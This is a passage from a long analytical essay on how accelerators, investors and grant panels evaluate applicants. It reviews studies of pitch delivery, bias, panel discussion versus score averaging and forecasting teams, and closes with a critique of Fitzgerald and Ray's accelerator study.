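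In Frieder's study, interviewers also took increasingly long to decide over the first four or so candidates, then decided faster with each one after that. The researchers suspect that the interviewers had too much to remember and began to use shortcuts. A founder who pitches late in a long day may therefore suffer less from comparison with the previous founder but get less thought.

### Delivery in accelerator pitches

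Large accelerators often first see founders in a short video submitted with the application. For *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma collected 1,139 of these videos from applicants to Y Combinator, Techstars and three other American accelerators between 2010 and 2019. The median video lasted 68 seconds. Software scored the founders' facial expressions ten times a second, along with their tone of voice and choice of words, and Hu and Ma combined the scores into one measure of how positive and passionate the pitch was. Tone of voice dominates this measure, while faces and words contribute little. When human raters compared pairs of videos, their choices matched the software's scores about 89% of the time.

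Accelerators funded 12.3% of the applicants whose pitches were in the most positive fifth, and 6.1% of those in the least positive fifth. The relationship hardly changed when Hu and Ma took education, work history and startup experience into account. A clip of about one second, from the founder's first word, predicted funding to some extent but added little predictive power beyond the full video, so the accelerators were apparently responding to more than a snap impression.

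Among the companies that got funding, those with more positive pitches had fewer employees by July 2019 and were less likely to raise further venture capital or to have a working website, which Hu and Ma used as a sign of survival.

Accelerators could produce this result by holding passionate founders to a lower standard, even if passion doesn't harm a company. Suppose an accelerator scores businesses from 0 to 10, and funds passionate founders who score at least 6 but reserved founders only if they score at least 8. If scores are evenly spread, the passionate founders it funds will average 8 and the reserved ones 9, even if delivery makes no difference to how any company does. Hu and Ma prefer this explanation. If accelerators gave delivery the weight it deserved, the companies with better pitches should normally do at least as well as the others. But only about 97 of the 1,139 pitches won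 a place, so a few companies could strongly affect the comparison.

Hu and Ma also ran an experiment to see why delivery is persuasive. They had 102 master's students in a Yale entrepreneurial finance class each watch ten pitches, choose which companies to back and estimate their chances. Students were rewarded for being right. For each standard deviation of extra positivity in a pitch, the students raised their estimate of a funded company's chance of survival by 2 percentage points, but the actual survival rate was about 12 points lower. Hu and Ma estimate that such false beliefs account for 82% of the bias towards positive pitches, and that a preference for positive founders accounts for the other 18%. The split depends on the survival of a small number of companies, and students who will never work with a founder have less reason than investors to care whether she is pleasant.

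Enthusiasm doesn't always help founders, even in raising money. Georgia Tech's *Entrepreneurs Excitement and Enthusiasm* describes an analysis of 1,460 Kickstarter video pitches in which founders who stayed at their peak excitement for too long did worse. In Lab Manager's *Emotions May Play a Key Role in Pitching a Business Idea Successfully*, researchers report that founders whose faces moved between happiness, anger and fear were more successful than those who only looked happy. Founders can presumably learn to control both their excitement and their expressions, and a judge who relies on delivery would then partly be measuring how well they were coached.

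### The founder's sex and looks

In Hu and Ma's data, a less positive pitch reduced the chance of funding nine times as much for all-female teams as for all-male ones. When men and women pitched together, only the men's delivery seemed to matter, although there were too few mixed teams to be confident of this.

*Investors Prefer Entrepreneurial Ventures Pitched by Attractive Men* (Brooks, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reports on three American pitch competitions and two experiments. Men's pitches did better than women's even when the content was identical, and 68% of the choices went to men, according to MIT News' *Study says attractive men fare best in gaining venture capital*. Good looks made men 36% more persuasive, according to Knowledge at Wharton, but made no difference for women.

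Because the content was the same, people who preferred the man's pitch can't have been reacting to a better business plan. Investors might correctly predict that a male founder will find it easier to raise money later, from other investors with the same bias, but acting on that prediction would perpetuate the bias. Brooks and colleagues did not test the prediction, since they measured persuasion rather than how the companies turned out. Adding judges would not remove a bias that most of them share, but an accelerator can reduce it by having judges score the written application before they see or hear the founder.

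### Gut feel and rare successes

Laura Huang, a co-author of that study, has also defended investors' intuition. In *Managing the Unknowable* (2015), she and Jone Pearce used qualitative work, a field experiment and a four-year follow-up to study angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies. The investors expected to lose their whole stake in most companies and were looking for the rare one that would make up for the losses. They used both financial analysis and intuition, but usually followed their intuition when the two conflicted. Their assessments of the entrepreneur predicted which companies would be extraordinarily profitable four years later.

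This does not necessarily contradict Hu and Ma, because the two pairs of researchers measured different things. Hu and Ma mostly compared typical outcomes, and few of their companies were old enough to have been sold or gone public. Suppose one investor puts $1 million into each of 20 companies, and 12 survive and return $2 million each, for a total of $24 million. Another invests the same way and has only eight survivors, but one returns $50 million and the others $2 million each, for a total of $64 million. The second investor earns more despite a lower survival rate. Hu and Ma did check whether positive pitches were more common among the top tenth of their companies by funding or employment, and found a relationship that was either negative or too noisy to interpret. This is some evidence that delivery is not a sign of rare success, though being in the top tenth of a young cohort is a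 poor proxy for becoming a company worth billions.

Huang and Pearce also use "gut feel" to mean something broader than a first impression. Their investors combined their feelings about the founder with experience and formal analysis. An investor might do this well and still be too easily impressed by a passionate voice in a one-minute video. So their result supports having experienced investors assess the founder as well as the business plan, but it doesn't show that the first minute of a meeting deserves much weight or that investors need to form their view together.

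A systematic follow-up is much better evidence than investors' stories about founders they were sure would succeed. If one company in 100 becomes a huge success, an investor who picks 50 at random has about a 39% chance of backing at least one. An investor whose gut feel doubles the chance of success for each pick has a 64% chance. Many unskilled investors will therefore have backed a huge success, and more than a third of the skilled ones will have backed none. Huang and Pearce avoid this problem by looking across many decisions, but extraordinary successes are rare in any sample, and the investors' own help may explain some of them. To separate foresight from help, researchers would need to record investors' gut feel about companies they turned down and see how many succeeded.

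## What discussion does to expert scores in grant panels and forecasting teams

Employers seldom record what each interviewer thought before a panel discussion, so it is hard to tell what the discussion changed, but research funders often keep such records. Their reviewers usually score a written proposal alone, then meet to discuss it and either score it again or agree on a rating. A few researchers have also had separate panels judge the same proposals, which shows how much a result depends on who is on the panel.

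### Two panels in Finland

In 2012, Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues published an experiment run with the Academy of Finland, a public research funder. They paired 30 reviewers by expertise and randomly split each pair between two panels. Both panels judged the same 65 proposals in clinical medicine and epidemiology. In each panel, two reviewers separately scored each proposal on a six-point scale, and the panel then discussed it and agreed on a rating.

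The researchers compared the panels twice, once using the agreed ratings and once using the plain average of each panel's two initial scores. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau's 2026 review of randomised experiments on peer review, reports the results.

| How well the two panels matched | Agreed ratings | Averages of first scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement beyond chance (weighted kappa; 1 is perfect) | 0.23 | 0.23 |
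| Proposals rated at least two points apart | 26% | 14% |
| Proposals on the same side of the funding line | 42 of 65 | 45 of 65 |

Boudreau concludes that averaging did at least as well as discussion on every measure. The second row overstates averaging's advantage, though, because the mean of two scores tends to lie nearer the middle of the scale than either score. Large gaps therefore become rarer even if the panels agree no better about which proposals are good. In the last row, the difference is only three proposals. On these results alone I would call it a draw, but discussion also took up thirty experts' time, which favors averaging.

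The study was also too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either method. The confidence interval was 0.08 to 0.39 for the agreed ratings and 0.00 to 0.46 for the averages. The agreed ratings were lower on average than the reviewers' first scores, and Boudreau thinks this may reflect caution rather than new information.

Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio (2007) had reached a similar conclusion about research fellowships in *Examining the value added by committee discussion in the review of applications*. Two committee members scored each proposal in depth, presented their reviews and took questions, and then the whole committee scored it. The discussion and second round of scoring made the process no fairer or more effective than using the scores from before the meeting.

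### Agreement inside the room

For *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues filmed discussions like these. They recruited 42 people who had experience reviewing for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and formed four panels to judge a common pool of 25 real cancer research applications. In each panel, three reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half for about 15 minutes each, and the reviewers scored those again.

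After discussion, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores within a panel shrank from about 1.9 points to 0.9. But for the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the panels' averages grew from 0.7 points to 1.3.

An application the researchers call "Molloy" shows how this can happen. In each of two panels, the three reviewers' first scores averaged 3.0. In one panel, the average was still 3.0 after the discussion. In the other, all three reviewers had moved to 4 when the chair remarked that 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. One reviewer then changed to 5, and the other two immediately did the same.

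The members of a panel can't use their own agreement as evidence that they are right. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a proposal deserves 60 points out of 100. In panel A, an enthusiast persuades the others to score it too high, and in panel B, a sceptic persuades them to score it too low.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before discussion | 40, 60, 80 | 45, 55, 80 |
| Average before | 60 | 60 |
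| Scores after discussion | 73, 75, 77 | 46, 48, 50 |
| Average after | 75 | 48 |

Both panels started with the right average and wide disagreement, and finished with the wrong average and a spread of four points. With a funding line at 65, they would make opposite decisions. Members of either panel would probably think the meeting had gone well, but their scores would have looked just as consistent to them if the discussion had led everyone to 60 instead.

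Comparing panels exposes this kind of error, but not a bias that both panels share.

It is less certain that discussion drives panels apart. The widening gap in Pier's study is based on 12 applications and was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Panels discussed only applications with good first scores, so the average scores were already close together before the meetings. On another measure, agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to 0.10, but the first figure includes applications that no panel discussed. Among the discussed applications alone, agreement was about zero even before the meetings. The Finnish and American results together suggest that discussion makes members of a panel agree more with each other without bringing separate panels closer.

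NIH rules also produce some of the agreement. NIH expects panel members who were not assigned an application to score it within the range announced by the three assigned reviewers, or to tell the panel that they are scoring outside it.

Pier and colleagues found 71 remarks about scoring itself. In 56 of them, reviewers explained their own scores, and in the other 15 someone challenged a colleague's. Panels with more challenges had many more score changes, whereas explanations made little difference. The study covered only four panels, so this is only weak evidence that people change their scores when a colleague challenges them.

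### How many decisions change

Carpenter and colleagues (2015) compared two years of face-to-face panel meetings with two years of teleconferences, according to *Peer review of health research funding proposals*. The panels had seven to twelve experts, along with lay reviewers. Discussion changed scores only slightly, and slightly less by telephone than in person. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that discussion moves 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

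That can affect a large share of the winners. If a funder has 100 proposals and money for 20, and 10 proposals cross the funding line, five in each direction, a quarter of the grants go to different people.

Meetings sometimes change far more than this. Heyard, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking as an alternative to consensus*, examined 1,006 proposals for European research training networks. At least three experts scored each proposal before meeting to agree on a rating. The researchers ranked the proposals from the experts' first scores, using a statistical model that allowed for some experts being more generous than others. Under that ranking, 20 of the 70 proposals that the meetings put on the funding list would have been funded outright, 16 would have entered a lottery for borderline cases and 34 would have been rejected.

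Heyard and colleagues conclude that the first scores poorly predict the final decisions and suggest using them only to weed out the weakest proposals. But the differences between the scores and the decisions could equally mean that the meetings were unreliable. Without a second set of meetings or data on how the projects turned out, nobody can tell whether the first scores or the final decisions were better.

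One case does favour the meetings. Three experts gave a proposal 91, 86 and 92 points out of 100, but it received 55 at the meeting after someone pointed out that supporting documents were missing. Averaging the first scores would not have corrected for this, although a clerk checking the documents against a list might have caught it.

*Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, September 2026) describes a trial in which the Volkswagen Foundation put 140 proposals through two selection processes. In the first, 323 applicants independently reviewed one another's proposals, about ten reviews each, and the foundation averaged the scores after dropping the highest and lowest. In the second, staff made a shortlist, two panellists scored each remaining proposal, and the eight-member panel met to discuss the best. The first process selected ten proposals and the second selected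 eleven, with only three in common.

Two random selections of that size would share about 0.8 proposals on average, so an overlap of three is better than chance, but not by much. The averaged scores were not very stable either. When Butters and colleagues repeatedly redrew the reviews at random from those they had, an average of only 5.5 of the original ten winners were selected again. The two processes also used different reviewers, so we can't attribute the whole difference to discussion. Applicants spent about 1,760 hours on independent scoring, compared with 279 hours for the entire panel process.

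Reviewers mostly like discussion. In a survey of 671 recent panel members by Gallo and colleagues, 70% found it useful for clarifying differences of opinion. But fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted responded, and people can easily mistake the comfort of agreeing for a better decision. Still, reviewers may notice when discussion corrects misunderstandings, even if the scores never show it. Nearly a third of respondents thought their latest chair had not managed the discussion effectively, so some of the disappointing results may come from badly run meetings.

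### Seeing other people's scores

In a discussion, reviewers learn their colleagues' reasons as well as their scores. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested the effect of the scores alone in *Social Influence among Experts*. For a Harvard Medical School competition, 277 medical school faculty scored 47 short proposals online, from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). After entering a score, most reviewers saw a made-up range of scores attributed to other experts, set entirely above or below their own score. Everyone was anonymous, and the competition used only the first scores to choose winners.

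Reviewers who were shown invented scores changed 47% of their own, usually by one point and in all but one case towards the invented scores. Reviewers in a control group saw only their own scores again and changed none.

Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education that it is generally good for experts to take each other's opinions into account (*Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*). But when experts move their scores towards each other's, the group's average changes only if some move more than others.

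In the experiment, women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs about 24 points less often than others. As a rough measure of quality, the study used how close a reviewer's first score was to the other reviewers' average. This had almost no correlation with citation counts. The highly cited reviewers' opinions would therefore have counted for more, although they were no more accurate by that measure.

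Low scores may also influence reviewers more than high ones. Reviewers who had given a 7 or 8 lowered it 64% of the time, while those who had given one of the lowest scores raised it only 24% of the time. However, the experiment didn't randomise whether reviewers at the ends of the scale saw higher or lower scores, because someone who has given an 8 can only see lower ones. In the middle of the scale, where this was randomised, reviewers changed their scores about half the time in either direction. A reviewer who gives a 1 may also have found a fatal flaw, in which case other people's enthusiasm is a poor reason to raise the score.

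Lane and colleagues (2022) combined this competition with a second one, for research on the microbiome, in which 92 reviewers scored 50 proposals. According to Boudreau, reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.75 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.43. Lane and colleagues also found that reviewers who had seen lower scores paid more attention to weaknesses when explaining their changes. They conclude that sharing scores favours safe projects. The first competition is in both papers, so these findings don't independently confirm Teplitskiy's result.

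If the asymmetry is real, it hurts proposals that divide opinion. Suppose one proposal gets an 8 and a 2, and another gets two 5s. Both average 5. If the 8 has a 64% chance of dropping a point and the 2 has a 24% chance of gaining one, the divisive proposal's expected average falls to 4.8, a small loss but enough to matter in a close competition.

Who speaks first may matter less than people fear, at least when everyone has already written a review. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) describes an experiment at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in which the organisers randomly varied whether a favourable or an unfavourable reviewer opened the online discussion of a paper. They found no evidence that this affected whether the conference accepted the paper.

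### Whether panel scores predict research results

All these studies measure agreement or changes in scores, not whether the reviewers were right. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) tested whether NIH panel scores predicted research output, using more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. After controlling for the scientists' publication records, earlier grants and institutions, they found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents.

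Li and Agha made these adjustments to measure the panels' incremental validity. As *Does peer review choose the best science?* points out, a panel that simply favoured elite universities could appear to predict success.

Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall replied in 2016 with a reanalysis of the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, and found that the scores were poor at distinguishing more productive grants from less productive ones. The two findings are compatible, because any correlation weakens within a narrow band of good applications (range restriction), and a panel may be able to tell good proposals from mediocre ones but not the best from the very good. Boudreau reaches much the same view of peer review in general. But a funder that can support only one application in ten has to distinguish among the top applications.

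Neither analysis settles whether discussion helps. Reviewers gave the NIH scores after the meetings, and their first scores might have predicted citations just as well. Citations are also an imperfect measure of scientific value, since well-known scientists can attract them regardless of the quality of their work.

### Facts that only one person knows

The best theoretical argument for discussion is that people know different things. Averaging combines their conclusions, but a conversation can combine their evidence.

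In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had the most good qualities. When every student read the full profiles, 83% of the groups chose A. In another version, each student read only some of A's good points, so that most of them preferred candidate B, although each group together had all the information. Psychologists call this arrangement a "hidden profile". Only 24% of these groups chose A, about the same as the share of students who had preferred A before the discussion.

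The group spends most of its time on what everyone already knew, partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each of four people independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to only one of them has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). Members who already favour one option also have little reason to search for facts about the other.

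Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups mentioned far more of their shared information than of the information only one member had. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everybody had all the facts.

In these experiments, an average of first impressions would usually have picked B too, because the researchers deliberately gave most members a misleading set of facts. The groups could find the right answer only through discussion, and they mostly failed to do so. An organisation can make this easier by telling each member which part of the evidence they are responsible for and asking for facts before preferences.

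### Debates and forecasting teams

Groups do better when members can check one another's reasoning. In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment with a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. People first answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, alone. They then debated some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of people's first answers.

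Those four groups contained only 20 people, so this is strong evidence that conversation can add information. Someone who doesn't know the tower's height may still know how tall a storey is, and the others can judge whether the calculation makes sense.

The groups also debated separately, so their errors could cancel when the researchers averaged their answers. The same would happen with the two invented grant panels, whose final averages of 75 and 48 have a mean of 61.5, close to the correct 60. An organisation with ten judges might therefore do better with two separate groups of five than with one large meeting.

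Forecasting tournaments are closer to investors' work because nobody knows the answers yet. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned volunteers to forecast world events alone or in online teams of about a dozen. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

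Team members shared articles, questioned one another's reasoning and updated their forecasts, but each person entered a separate probability, and the project combined these by formula. Members also got training in teamwork and regular accuracy scores, from which they could learn whose judgement to trust on which subjects.

Some of the teams' 23% advantage may have come from members copying one another's forecasts. But copying probably wasn't the whole explanation, because in a later comparison by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017), team forecasts combined using a more elaborate formula beat prediction market prices.

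The forecasters answered many precise questions and often learned the outcome within months. A startup investor would struggle to reproduce these conditions because investors get little feedback, and it comes late.

### When talking helps

Discussion can improve a group's score by giving more weight to the members who know most. Suppose five judges have no bias and their errors are independent. One of them is an expert whose scores typically miss by 10 points, and the other four typically miss by 20. If judge i has error variance σᵢ² and gets a share wᵢ of the total influence, then

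expected squared error of the group = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²

| Who gets the influence | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 68 |
| Half to the expert, the rest shared equally | 50 |
| Half to one of the others, the rest shared equally | 120 |

Giving the expert half the influence works best here, but giving that much influence to the wrong person does much more harm than giving it to the expert does good. To beat a plain average, the group would have to identify the expert about three times in four, compared with one in five by chance. Forecasting teams with accuracy scores might manage that. A panel that defers to its most famous member probably won't, judging by the weak link between citation counts and review quality in Teplitskiy's experiment.

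Discussion can also correct errors that everybody shares. Suppose all five judges overlook a missing document and score a proposal 30 points too high. Their average is also 30 points too high. If one judge notices and scores the proposal correctly but keeps quiet, the average is still 24 points too high. If she tells the others and they check, the error disappears. This works best for facts that people can verify, such as whether a company owns its patents. It is less promising for claims such as "she has what it takes", which the others can't check.

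Discussion is most useful when members have different evidence, bring it up and can tell whether it is right. If they have all read the same slide deck and disagree mainly about taste, they have little to gain from discussion. The break-even calculation for correlated judges gives the improvement a discussion must achieve, and these conditions indicate where that improvement could come from.

### Estimate-talk-estimate

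Judges can get some of these benefits without having to agree. The procedure is called estimate-talk-estimate, and an accelerator could run it like this:

1. Each judge scores the company alone and writes down the main reasons.
2. A chair shows everyone the scores without names. The judges explain the facts and arguments behind the differences, starting with information only one of them has.
3. Each judge privately enters a second score, which may be the same as the first.
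4. The accelerator averages the second scores and keeps both sets.

In a small laboratory study published in 1973, David Gustafson and colleagues compared four ways for groups to estimate probabilities: averaging separate estimates, talking before estimating, exchanging written estimates without talking, and estimating separately, talking, then estimating again. The last method, called estimate-talk-estimate, was the most accurate. The study did not test how groups choose people or projects.

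*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) describes a randomised trial of whether reviewers cling to a score once they have written it down. Some reviewers first scored a flawed version of a paper and then saw it corrected, while others saw only the corrected version. The flaw lowered the first scores, but after the correction, the two groups' scores did not differ detectably. Reviewers could apparently change their minds when they had a clear reason to.

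NIH panels and Obrecht's fellowship committees already used something close to this procedure, so it doesn't guarantee better decisions. But the NIH reviewers assigned to an application announce their final scores aloud, and most other panel members haven't been assigned it. An accelerator could keep the second scores private and count only those from judges who have read the file. Even then, the second scores won't always be closer together than the first, as experts found when they assessed the sihek's disease risks.

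An accelerator that keeps its judges' scores from before and after discussion can check whether discussion improves their predictions. If the later scores predict companies' results no better than the earlier ones, it can skip the meeting for most applications and hold one only when a judge has a fact the others need. It would need many companies and several years to be sure, and it should also track the companies it rejected.

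## One accelerator that scored startups alone and then in a group

Staff at the American accelerator that Fitzgerald and Ray studied scored startups alone from written files, then interviewed the better ones together, discussed them and scored them again. Fitzgerald and Ray conclude that the group scores were less biased and led to better picks. Their study is the closest thing to a direct test of group evaluation by investors with money at stake, but the discussion was only one of several changes between the two sets of scores.

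### From written files to joint interviews

The junior employee first screened out only obviously unsuitable applications, such as half-empty forms and local businesses with no plans to grow. Judges then scored each remaining startup's file from 0 to 100, giving roughly equal weight to the market, the team and "traction", meaning early signs of demand such as paying users.

The firm made judges work from home at this stage so that they could not compare notes. On average, a judge scored about 200 files in two days, or one every six minutes if they worked ten hours a day.

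The second interview lasted 45 minutes, compared with 30 for the first. In both rounds, judges submitted their scores only after all the interviews and discussions. In the second round, they gave a single overall score, and a partner's score usually counted 1.5 times as much as another employee's. Only second-round scores decided which startups got in.

| | Written file, alone | First interview | Second interview |
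|---|---|---|---|
| Startups scored | 1,562 | about 540 | about 260 |
| Individual scores | 13,518 | 3,401 | 1,663 |
| Judges per startup (median) | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Average score | 53 | 49 | 48 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 17 | 23 | 30 |

The numbers of startups interviewed are estimates based on how many scores the judges gave. Not counting the discussions, the interviews took about 2,900 hours of judges' time, roughly twice as long as the judges spent reading files.

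Judges who read the same file often disagreed. Fitzgerald and Ray put the standard deviation of solo scores for a single startup at 17 points and the gap between the upper and lower quartiles at 29 points. If the firm had used each startup's lowest solo score instead of the average, almost half of the 120 startups it admitted might not have got an interview.

The figure of 17 may be too high, because the paper's summary table seems to give the same number for the spread of all the solo scores, including differences between startups. If so, the paper's regressions imply that, after allowing for each startup's quality and each judge's generosity, judges differed by about 11 points when scoring alone, 16 after the first interview and 21 after the second. Whichever solo figure is right, judges disagreed more after talking than before. Some of the increase must come from the scoring method, since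 a total of three sub-scores tends to be less extreme than one overall score. But the scores show no sign of the convergence that discussion produced on grant panels.

### Founders who resemble the judge

In the solo round, judges gave a startup higher scores when they shared a trait with at least one of its founders. Fitzgerald and Ray compared judges who had read the same file and adjusted for how generously each judge usually scored, so neither the startup's quality nor the judge's leniency can explain the difference. The table gives the extra points for each shared trait, with standard errors in brackets. The true value probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

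| Judge and founder share | Alone, all startups | Alone, startups without revenue | After first interview, all startups | After first interview, startups without revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 4 (2) | 7 (3) | 1 (3) | 1 (4) |
| Ethnicity | 5 (2) | 8 (2) | 2 (4) | 2 (3) |
| University | 5 (3) | 6 (3) | 0 (5) | 4 (6) |
| Former employer | 0 (3) | 1 (3) | −1 (4) | 1 (3) |

Fitzgerald and Ray report that judges scored startups 8% to 11% higher when they shared a founder's sex, ethnicity or university. These effects appeared almost entirely among startups without revenue and among first-time founders. Hard facts about the business, such as a working prototype or paying users, mattered at least four times as much as a shared background.

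Averaging scores does not remove this kind of bias if some founders resemble more of the judges than others do. Suppose seven men and two women score a startup, and each judge adds four points for founders of the same sex. The average score rises by 3.1 points for an all-male team and by 0.9 for an all-female team. That gap of about two points could decide which of two similar startups gets an interview.

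The estimates depend on only 24 judges. The standard errors account for the correlation between scores of the same startup, but not between the hundreds of scores that reflect one judge's tastes. Two or three judges with a strong preference for their own university could produce much of the university effect, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the standard errors in the table imply.

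*How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reported no general bias against all-female, all-Black or all-Hispanic teams. Its regression could hardly have detected one, because it compares judges of the same startup, and a team's makeup is the same for every judge. The only exceptions are startups that applied again with a different team. The December 2025 version drops the finding of no general bias from its main analysis.

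### Prejudice or useful knowledge

A judge who favours founders from her own university may know something relevant, such as which of its courses are hardest. Evidence from venture investing is mixed. Garfinkel, Mayer, Strebulaev and Yimfor found that investments were more likely to end in a stock market listing if the investor and a founder had attended the same university. In the abstract of a working paper, Can Huang reports that when a venture firm hired a partner who brought a new alumni network, the new ties raised its investments in startups with alumni founders by about 8%, but also raised failure rates by 23% and lowered acquisition rates by 18%. These findings are compatible, because investors can find good deals through a network and also make bad ones because of it.

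Fitzgerald and Ray favour the explanation based on prejudice because the judges had not yet met the founders and so could not have learned private information from them. But a judge can know what a degree from her own university is worth without talking to a founder. The concentration among startups without revenue doesn't show which explanation is right either, because a judge with no sales figures may rely more on prejudice, on background knowledge or on both.

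A better test is whether judges who resembled the founders predicted success less accurately than their colleagues. Fitzgerald and Ray say in their introduction that these judges did, but the paper's main tables do not include this comparison.

### Whether the bias disappeared

After the interviews, none of the shared traits had a statistically significant effect on scores. Fitzgerald and Ray take this as evidence that meeting and talking as a group reduced the bias. The estimates fell, but they also became less precise. For shared ethnicity, the plausible range after the first interview runs from about −6 to +10 points, which includes the original estimate of 5. The drop from the solo estimate is less than one standard error of the difference for each of sex, ethnicity and university.

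Fitzgerald and Ray reply that a lack of statistical power is an unlikely explanation because they still had 3,401 scores from the first interview and 1,663 from the second. But their estimates became less precise. With a quarter as many scores, one would expect standard errors to double, and some of theirs nearly did.

The paper's best evidence comes from first-time founders. In the solo round, these founders gained 6 points from a judge of the same sex, 9 from one of the same ethnicity and 7 from one who had attended the same university. After the first interview, the figures were −2, 1 and −1. Each fell by 8 points, a drop just short of conventional statistical significance. The bias therefore probably shrank for this group, though some of it may well have remained.

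The pool of startups had changed too. Isaac Hacamo discussed the paper at a conference two months before the December version appeared. In *Discussion of “Group Decision Making Under Real World Uncertainty”*, Hacamo (2025) pointed out that the firm tended to choose startups with revenue, for which judges had shown no bias even when they worked alone. The bias could therefore seem to vanish because the startups most exposed to it were no longer in the pool.

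Revenue seems to explain only a little of the fall. Startups without revenue accounted for 40% of the solo scores and 32% of the scores after the first interview. If nothing else had changed, this would have reduced the average ethnicity effect from about 3.8 points to 3.3. First-time founders made up a larger share of the interviews than of the files. But interviewed startups differ from the rest in other ways. Hacamo suggested a simple check, rerunning the solo analysis with only the startups that later got interviews, but the December version does not include it.

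Even if the bias did shrink, the discussion may not have caused it. A judge who has just questioned a founder for half an hour has less need to rely on the founder's university, whether or not colleagues say anything afterwards.

Fitzgerald and Ray also looked at the judges' written comments. In the solo round, judges who resembled a founder were 17 percentage points less likely to explain their score. When they did comment, they devoted more of the comment to the team. These differences disappeared after the second interview, and Fitzgerald and Ray think social pressure made judges focus on the business. That is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that an interview gives everyone more to write about. The abstract also lists interview recordings as evidence, but the main tables report results only from the written comments.

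### How much of the first opinion survived

Judges' solo scores had surprisingly little influence on their later scores. If a judge working alone scored a startup 10 points higher than her colleagues did, after adjusting for her usual generosity, she scored it on average only 2.6 points higher after the first interview and 1.5 points higher after the second. Her solo score had even less influence if she shared a founder's sex, ethnicity or university.

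Fitzgerald and Ray see this as a sign that the judges were open-minded and learned from founders and colleagues. But a score based on six minutes of reading contains a lot of occasion noise, and some of the judges' original preferences would have disappeared even if they had only reread the files a few weeks later, without an interview or a discussion. The firm never had them do this, so nobody knows how much of the change came from learning.

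The paper also states that judges' scores after the first interview differed by 15% to 25% from their own solo scores. This range seems to come from the same regression, whose coefficients run from 0.15 to 0.26. Those coefficients measure how much of an opinion persisted, not how far the scores moved.

### Startups picked by the group and startups picked alone

To compare the quality of the choices, Fitzgerald and Ray asked which startups would have got in if the firm had taken those with the highest average solo scores. The firm would have turned down 94 of the 120 startups it admitted and taken 88 that it rejected. The researchers compared these two groups, leaving out startups on which the two methods agreed.

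Only 26 of the admitted startups would have got in on their solo scores. If the firm had interviewed about 540 startups and picked 120 of them at random, about 27 of those picked would also have got in on their solo scores. That number would have been about 16 if the firm interviewed a tenth of its applicants, as the paper's description suggests. Among the startups it interviewed, solo rank therefore seems to have had little to do with admission. The interviews and discussions must have added a lot of information, a lot of noise or some of each.

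| Outcome | Startups picked only by the group scores, compared with those picked only by the solo scores | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Out of business | 14 percentage points less likely | 2 to 26 points |
| Later funding rounds | 0.5 more, for a startup that would otherwise have had one | 0 to 1 more |
| Later funding | $40,000 more, for a startup that would otherwise have raised $1 million | almost nothing to $80,000 |
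| Latest known valuation | 34% higher | 2% lower to 83% higher |

The paper reports the last three results on a logarithmic scale, so the table converts them. The valuation result covers only 119 of the 182 startups, because the researchers could not get a later valuation for the others.

All four results favour the group scores. But the firm admitted all of the 94 startups and none of the 88. The admitted startups received an average investment of $165,000, less about $33,000 in fees, and 12 weeks of training, with a chance to pitch to other investors at the end. The typical applicant had about six months of cash left. The money alone might only postpone a failure, but good advice and introductions could help for years.

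The accelerator's own investment alone might explain the funding results. Fitzgerald and Ray counted all funding rounds after the application, and their definition does not exclude the accelerator's money. If the databases recorded that money as a funding round, every admitted startup automatically gained one round, which is twice the difference in the table. The $165,000 investment is about four times the estimated difference in funding for a startup that would otherwise have raised $1 million.

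*Beyond Demo Day* (Baek and Hegde, 2026) estimates that most accelerators leave startups worse off than they would have been without one, while a few produce large gains. If this firm was one of the majority, the comparison understates how well the group chose. But the firm ranked in the top 5% of more than 3,000 accelerators for successful exits, so it may be one of the few that help a lot, or it may just be good at choosing startups. The comparison can't show which. Hacamo asked for an analysis of all the startups that controlled for whether they had received venture funding, and warned that a handful of companies could be driving the results. The December version still compares only the 94 with the 88, and controls only for the cohort to which each startup applied.

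The comparison also doesn't test solo scoring against group scoring from the same starting point. Only startups whose solo scores were high enough to earn an interview received group scores, so nobody knows which ones the group would have chosen from all 1,562 files. The 88 rejected startups had all passed the solo stage too, since they had the highest solo scores of all. The comparison therefore tests whether to add interviews and discussion after solo scoring, which may be the more useful question for an accelerator that could never interview everyone.

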